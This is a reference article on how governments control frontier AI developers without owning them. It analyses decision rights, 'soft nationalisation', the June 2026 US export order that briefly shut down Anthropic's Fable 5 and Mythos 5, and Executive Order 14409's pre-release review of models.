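# Government control of frontier AI short of nationalisation

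## Owning an AI company and controlling what it does

Governments can control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while private companies continue to build and sell it. A ministry can forbid a company to sell a model, choose which customers get early access, or buy the model on terms that specify how soldiers may use it. Parliaments can set release rules by law, and some politicians want the state to take shares in the companies. Some of these measures are ordinary regulation, but others give the government decisions that a company's directors used to make. Some writers on AI policy call this second kind of control soft nationalisation, though the company remains privately owned.

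Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. Two well-known families are Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and the GPT series, from its rival OpenAI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that few firms build such models, so the law can reach the industry without a large expansion of the state.

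### From training to release

A company first trains a model by having computers process enormous collections of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Engineers then refine it for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment, reports that developers increasingly seek improvements at this stage. A government that controlled only the first large training run would therefore not control part of what makes a model capable.

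Testing starts during training and continues after it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff evaluate a model before deployment to find out whether it has reached a new tier of risk in fields such as cyberattack or biological weapons. If the remaining risk is higher than OpenAI accepts, the company holds the model back until it has added safeguards.

Companies can release a model to different degrees. Their own staff may use it for months before any customer sees it. A limited release then gives access to selected customers, and a general release gives access to everyone. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, and nobody can recall the copies after that.

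Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, staff regularly write a report on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally make the final decision on whether the report is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk its competitors already create.

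OpenAI's procedure has more layers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Both companies make the decision internally, and government officials contribute advice at most.

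Until the summer of 2026, the companies also chose which customers got new models first. Anthropic picked the partners of Project Glasswing, who received its model Mythos early because it was good at finding security holes in software, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme called Daybreak. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could have new models from both developers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that a White House official disputed part of this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Nobody in the dispute suggested that the government owned either company.

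### Ownership and the seven decision rights

Nationalisation transfers ownership of a company, and with it full control, to the state. The owner appoints the managers, who make all the other decisions. Governments have often wanted only some of this control. In the United States, nuclear technology began in a government programme, and private firms later entered the field under strict regulation, though none may develop nuclear weapons. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) interprets the state's growing claims over AI in the same way, as a wish to control the strategic applications and not to own the underlying science.

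A state can also own part of an AI company without controlling it. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) discusses forms of public stake that include small holdings of non-voting shares, which would give the state an income but no say in the company's affairs. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) accordingly separates the question of which forms of ownership share out AI's gains from the question of which strengthen public oversight.

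To compare cases, one has to take control apart. This reference does so with seven decision rights, where a decision right is the authority to settle a given question about a model or its maker. The list is the reference's own yardstick and has no standing in law:

1. whether to train a model;
2. whether to release it;
3. to whom;
4. for which uses;
5. who holds the weights;
6. who appoints the company's managers;
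7. who takes the profits.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, says that the word "nationalization" obscures as much as it explains, and that the more precise issues are custody of the systems, authority over release, control of access and the final say. The yardstick overlaps with this list but adds managers and profits, because those may be all a government acquires when it buys shares.

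In an ordinary private company, all seven rights belong to the owners or to people answerable to them, subject to the general law. Anthropic is a little unusual because it designed its trust to elect, in time, a majority of the board. Full nationalisation transfers all seven rights to the state, which then takes the profits, appoints the managers, holds the weights and, through the managers, decides on training, release, customers and uses. A regulator can regulate training, release, customers or uses directly without taking ownership of the company.

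A government can also acquire only part of a right. If it can forbid a release but not order one, it has a veto, which gives it much less control than full authority over releases. A government that is only told about a release in advance gains information but no right over the release. Much of the confusion over what counts as nationalisation comes from failing to distinguish between full authority, a veto and advance notice.

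### Convergence Analysis's account of soft nationalisation

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the AI policy research organisation Convergence Analysis, distinguishes soft nationalisation from total nationalisation. Cheng defines total nationalisation as turning a private company into a public asset that the government fully owns and controls. Soft nationalisation covers a wide set of policy measures that a government can use to increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private industry. These measures may let the government reach its main goals without taking full ownership. Cheng also uses the term for the process in which a government adds and strengthens such measures as its national security concerns grow.

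Cheng forecasts how the American government would behave and does not recommend any of the measures. Cheng expects Washington to turn to full nationalisation only as a last resort, because of the legal, political and practical obstacles.

The measures fall into thirteen groups of four kinds. Three groups concern management: government oversight of the companies, government participation in running them, and joint projects. Four limit operations: what a company may develop, whom it may serve, what customers may do with the model, and how much computing power anyone may use. Four concern security: rules for staff, control of research information, cybersecurity, and containment of the models. The last two are financial: state shareholdings, and special treatment of profits and taxes.

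Within each group, the measures range from mild to severe, and many have a precedent in another American industry. Oversight could range from regular reports to officials who work permanently inside an AI company, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at power stations. The government could take part in management by holding board seats or appointing executives; the precedent is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies that it took control of in the financial crisis of 2008. The most severe measure concerning customers would make a government agency the sole distributor of advanced AI, much as the Department of Energy manages uranium. Government shareholdings could grow to a majority, as at General Motors in 2009, or to a complete buyout, as with the railway company Conrail in 1976.

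*Soft Nationalization* also describes three invented scenarios in which a government combines such measures. In the mildest, set in 2027, foreign states lure away researchers, and Washington restricts where key staff may work and travel. In the middle one, set in 2029, Washington receives intelligence about Chinese autonomous weapons. It then requires the companies to do military work, obtain security clearances for their researchers and accept government members on their boards, and it requires permits for advanced chips. In the most severe, set in 2035, a small biotechnology company has an AI technique that makes bioweapons easy to design, and the government buys the company outright.

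Because government control comes in degrees, some argue that the line between regulation and nationalisation will blur. No single measure turns one into the other. A government that asks for reports this year may ask for a board seat in three years, with each step seeming modest compared with the one before.

This is a persuasive description of how control might grow, but it has problems as a definition. Its most severe measures include a full state purchase, which is nationalisation in the ordinary sense. Its mildest include reports, audits and government contracts, which are common in many industries that nobody calls nationalised. Readers raised this second problem when the post appeared, and a co-author agreed that the term fits many of the individual measures poorly, especially monitoring and oversight. Kalash goes further, arguing that nationalisation begins with subsidies, dependence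 on government orders and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI is already under way. That standard would presumably also cover farming, which has long been subsidised.

The term "soft nationalisation" is more useful if it covers only measures that transfer decision rights from the company to the government. Requiring approval before a training run does this, but requiring only a report leaves the company free to proceed. The Cairo Review's essay orders government involvement in stages. The first, visibility, consists mainly of reporting, evaluation and disclosure, which transfer no decision rights on their own. Soft nationalisation in the narrower sense starts with the second stage, conditional permission, which gives the government a say over certain deployments and over who may use the model. The third, operational integration, reaches further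 into the company, with classified development and capacity that the government directs.

### Three hard examples

Three imaginary companies, all privately owned, help test the distinction between ownership and control. The first sells electricity. A regulator limits its prices and profit, requires it to supply every household in its area, and must approve any new power station. The second makes military equipment and sells it only to the defence ministry. The third can build whatever it likes but needs a minister's consent to launch each product. The table uses "build" instead of "training" and "key assets" instead of "weights" because only the third company has to be an AI developer.

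| Decision right | Electricity company | Defence contractor | Company that needs consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Company proposes, regulator can refuse | State, by ordering and paying | Company |
| Whether to release | Company must supply | State, as the only buyer | Company proposes, minister can refuse |
| To whom | State: every household in the area | State: itself | Company, subject to the minister's conditions |
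| For which uses | Customers | State, within the contract | Company, subject to the minister's conditions |
| Who holds the key assets | Company | Company or state, depending on the contract | Company |
| Who appoints the managers | Owners | Owners | Owners |
| Who takes the profits | Owners, up to the regulator's limit | Owners, at prices the state negotiates | Owners |

The state has a great deal of power over the electricity company, including some power over profits that it lacks in the minister's case, but this is still regulation. The rules are published in law, bind the regulator as well as the company, and apply to every supplier in the same position. Investors knew the rules when they put in their money. The managers run the business within those rules, and no official decides which factories may have electricity or for what purpose.

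In most industries, ordinary regulation sets conditions, and whoever meets them may proceed. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI with cars. An American agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, whereas AI testing began with voluntary promises by the companies. Laws on releasing AI models can also set conditions and let companies that meet them proceed. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union, and under it the company still judges for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable. Weak regulation can coexist with strong political control. If the reports from July are right, American AI companies were less regulated than carmakers while the White House chose some of their customers.

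Government purchasing leaves the defence contractor with similarly little independence. The contractor agrees to build a missile to the ministry's design without being legally required to. It could in principle refuse the next contract, but with no other buyer, refusing may put it out of business. The state therefore decides what the firm builds, for whom and for what use, while the owners keep their shares.

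Some real arrangements go further. A subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, part of the American nuclear weapons establishment, under contract to the Department of Energy, according to the acknowledgements in *AI Sovereignty* (2026). The Cairo Review predicts that American AI companies will gradually become more like defence companies, privately owned but dependent on the state, with security clearances, secret work and government priority in a crisis. How far this would go depends on how much of their income comes from elsewhere. A company with many commercial customers can afford to turn the Pentagon down, unlike the contractor in the example.

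Of the three companies, the one that needs the minister's consent is the clearest case of soft nationalisation, because the minister decides each launch on his own view of its merits. He may refuse without giving a reason, or agree on condition that certain customers wait and certain uses stay closed. His veto also discourages training, since managers who doubt that they will get consent have little reason to spend money on it. On paper, the company still looks the freest of the three, because it trains what it wants, keeps its weights and pays its own dividends. Unlike an owner, the minister cannot order it to build or launch anything.

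The United States may already have a system of this kind. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's review of new models as "de facto" licensing, meaning that developers treat permission as required although no statute requires it. The administration has not published the framework behind the review.

Needing a licence does not by itself make a company softly nationalised, though. Drug companies need approval for every new medicine, and few people would describe them that way. The drug regulator has to decide on evidence about safety and effect, following a procedure the company knows beforehand, and a court can review the decision. A minister whose consent worked like that would be acting as a regulator. Such criteria are hard to write for AI. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, doubts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light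 touch* that a single licensing body could grasp all the risks of so general a technology, and fears that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. If he is right, an AI licence will tend to resemble a minister's discretionary consent, even if it was modelled on drug approval.

American courts can treat a regulation as a "taking" of property, for which the government owes compensation, when it goes so far that it amounts to seizure. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* explains that courts consider the economic impact on the owner, the interference with what investors could reasonably expect, and the character of the government's action. Two of these factors concern money, so a company that had lost the final say over every launch but still earned well would probably struggle to win such a case. The absence of a taking is therefore poor evidence that control has stayed private.

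### What other governments need to know

The difference between owning a company and controlling what it does also matters for international agreements on AI. A government that promises to limit training has to be able to stop a private company from training, whoever owns the shares, and the other side has to judge from outside how much control that government has. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over military use as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims, while American analysts often regard China's AI companies as effectively nationalised. Each side then tends to see the other's measures as part of a military programme. It would be more useful for negotiators to ask who can halt a training run and who can refuse a release than to ask whether the state owns the companies, since both governments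 would say that it does not.

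## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the company shut both down worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Congress passed no new law for the purpose, and the government acquired no shares in Anthropic.

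### The alarm over Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and turn them into attacks. Anthropic said its staff had used the model to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that one of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and that the model produced 181 usable attacks from flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public and gave it only to the Glasswing partners, roughly 50 organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first.

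Officials were particularly worried about the banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos and similar models from other developers.

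Foreign governments and companies wanted to use the model to check their own code. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls. If that is right, officials were considering export controls before anyone had found the flaw that later became the reason for imposing them.

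### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government review of such models. The two products share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like part of a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection.

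Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Herrera and Nolan, citing people familiar with Amazon, describe what followed as nearly accidental. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's models.

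According to Axios, Amazon called officials that evening to share its report, and at least five other companies contacted the administration by the next morning. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps such conversations private.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ as well. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. According to the source, the call cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

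### What the order forbade

Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick described the application procedure and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

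The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters normally come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Those letters concerned sales to specific customers, mainly in China, while Lutnick's covered every foreigner in the world.

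Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions he cited. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

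A rule about foreign transfers could affect users in the United States because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there legally counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners, but a student visiting from abroad does. To obey the order while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to verify each user's nationality or residence status before the model replied. It had no reliable way to do that in real time, the order took effect immediately, and mistakes could be crimes. Americans lost access to Fable along with everyone else, although the order did not forbid them to use it.

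The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. Lutnick made the first concession in a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".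 Fable stayed under the original restrictions.

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The withdrawal came with conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence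 requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The June order covered two existing models, but the settlement also covers models Anthropic has not yet built.

### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The order depended on an unusual reading of export law. When a customer asks Fable a question, the weights stay on the servers and only text travels. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Industry has relied widely on these opinions, and they were still on the BIS website in late June.

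Commerce could reply that a model's technology leaks through its answers, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay raises this defence but finds it weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the similar risk of distillation is therefore a poor reason to treat access to a model as a release of its technology.

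Rozenshtein also considers the theory that the controlled item is the model's output. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled goods, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory avoids the question of remote access, since the user plainly receives the output. But it covers only dangerous outputs, so a ban on all foreign use would also require the government to show that Fable's safeguards did not work. The theory also fits the letter poorly, because Lutnick named the two models but did not name any category of output.

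In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take this as a sign that BIS lacked the power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove a doubt. The first of Lutnick's two provisions more obviously doesn't fit the order. It concerns military intelligence in named countries, but he also used it against people from other countries who had no link to military intelligence.

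Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers were more critical once they could read it. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, since no court has ruled against it.

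### The dispute over the reason

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its chief AI official, gave the government's side on X. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks considered the flaw serious enough to give a user a working cyber weapon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided everything by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

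Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said that the jailbreak was narrow and that the software flaws it exposed were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of an attack, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

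Anthropic had an interest in these results, but others shared its opinion. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, which is not a neutral source because it represented Legion LegalTech.

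The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced so far. An administration official told Axios that only Mythos had reached the level at which a model threatens national security. Someone who holds that view will worry about any weakness in Fable's safeguards, because the next user might get more out of it. That argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the jailbreak could produce more than it had, and the government has published none. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

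A flaw in Fable's safeguards also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the model with fewer restrictions. The quarrel over foreign partners would explain it better, though no official has publicly given that as the reason. The Cairo Review says there may have been classified information that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but that this was probably not the main cause. Others suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

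In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's involvement. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments. What CAISI told the department before 12 June has not been published.

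### Recalling a dangerous product

Governments recall contaminated food and cars with faulty brakes, and a model that helps criminals break into hospitals would deserve treatment at least as strict. Speed matters because attackers can exploit a known weakness long before an agency finishes writing a rule. Some secrecy is also justified, since published evidence might teach others the technique. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the order, Amodei himself had called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for government power to block models found unacceptably dangerous in those tests. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account, grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something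 similar.

As an instrument of control, the order was certainly fast and binding. Its procedure was much thinner:

- **Evidence:** the company says it received none in writing, and the public has received none at all.
- **Notice:** 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, or several hours of talks by the government's.
- **Appeal:** Anthropic could apply for a licence, but Lutnick published no criteria for granting one. His withdrawal letter, too, offers no hearing or appeal if he brings the controls back.
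- **Time limit:** none.

The order also did not go through review by other departments. State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Commerce alone could therefore impose the licence requirement worldwide, even though the other three departments would have had a say over a licence for a single foreign customer.

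On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to restore access.

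The two sides settled through private letters, so other developers still do not know what triggered the order or what satisfied the government, a problem raised in the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026). The think tank also fears that companies will share less about weaknesses in their models if openness leads to recalls. This is plausible, because after Amazon reported a flaw, its own customers lost access to the product.

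The government's case for haste weakens with each day after the order. An emergency can justify a letter without reasons on a Friday, but not making the company wait weeks for written evidence under a promise of confidentiality. Remedies short of a total shutdown were also conceivable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) criticises the lack of both a standard process for judging such risks and proportionate remedies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know them. The government could have acted just as quickly on 12 June under a power with a short expiry date and review by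 a judge able to examine secret evidence.

Kessler expects more rules on model releases, but he told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI may already have had this in mind on 26 June, when it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

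### The loss of access abroad

Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries before the order, according to Axios. Most of the people newly excluded were therefore citizens of friendly or neutral states. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) complained that the order treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as no less dangerous than anyone in China or Iran. The order made no exception for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release.

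Allies also waited longer to get Mythos back. The list of 26 June contained only American organisations, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners, including foreign ones. These partners had wanted the model to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. An American bank could resume that work while a European bank that had also been using Mythos had to wait for the US government to decide.

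Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The record supports him, since the shutdown hit American customers just as hard and followed from a technical difficulty that Anthropic explained at once. But the motive makes little practical difference to a foreign hospital or ministry that relies on an American model. The Cairo Review expects such interventions to make open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because Washington has less power to interrupt them.

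### Which decision rights moved

Commerce took control of two of the seven decision rights and influenced a third. The table separates what the order did while it was in force from what remained after 30 June.

| Decision right | Under the order | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Whether to release | Commerce could refuse any release to foreigners, which in practice stopped Fable for all | Anthropic, after government testing of important models; Commerce may reimpose controls |
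| To whom | Commerce, for foreigners; from 26 June it also approved the list for Mythos 5 | Anthropic for Fable; Anthropic and the government together for Mythos 5 |
| For which uses | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a stricter classifier developed with the government |
| Who holds the weights | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who appoints the managers | Anthropic's owners and trust | Anthropic's owners and trust |
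| Who takes the profits | Owners, without income from the two models | Owners |

Commerce could veto a release, but Lutnick could not have ordered Anthropic to launch Fable, lower its price or build a successor. He went further with Mythos 5 and approved customers by name, which gave him a say in whom Anthropic sold to. The government never asked to choose Anthropic's managers, but Lutnick addressed the withdrawal letter to Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, instead of Amodei. Spencer Fane's lawyers read this as a way of negotiating around a chief executive whom the administration disliked.

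## Government review before a model's release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department imposed its export order on Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to let the government test the most capable models before any customer received them. The order describes this arrangement as voluntary, but by the end of the month OpenAI had withheld a finished model from the public at the White House's request. By August, critics on both the left and the right were calling the arrangement a licensing system.

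### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order sets out the procedure (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) share the lead. They had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting CISA, the military, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order does not make clear whether the director decides only on the threshold or also on each model.

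The designation depends on cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testers, has only a consulting role through its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

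Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe it as a period before public release, and Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, for CNN, says only that the review comes 30 days "before release". The government is therefore meant to see a model first, followed by partners such as operators of critical infrastructure, and then everyone else. Since the order sets no length for the partner stage, the public could wait much longer than 30 days after officials first see a model.

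The order also does not specify what happens when the 30 days are over. It includes no pass mark, certificate or power to extend the review. Under its terms, a developer could hear the testers' objections and release the model the same day.

An earlier draft, from May, would have given the government more time, up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute and told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Several technology executives had reportedly objected to it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive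 and how mandatory the programme should be.

The winning side got a disclaimer that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The disclaimer does not bar such requirements outright, although a White House official later told Axios that the order does. It withholds authority only under section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, including Commerce's power over exports. Section 5 also denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not use the disclaimer to sue.

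### Testing under earlier agreements

American officials at NIST had already tested unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the agency their major new models both before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not include every frontier developer. NIST's testing centre later reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described these later agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

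OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April showed the limits of such testing. Britain's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before the launch. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that no developer should decide for itself whether such a model is safe to release. He allowed that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the testers. The June order gives testers more time with a model but still does not oblige developers to listen to them.

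### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

The first review took place before the framework existed. OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, whose strongest version it named Sol, and had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. According to reports the next day, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

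The source gave "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. The results in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only partly support the comparison. On one test of turning software flaws into attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's browser, Sol found flaws and components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Mythos had reportedly produced many usable attacks on Firefox, though the conditions may have differed. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the highest level of cyber risk in its rulebook, but said that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model.

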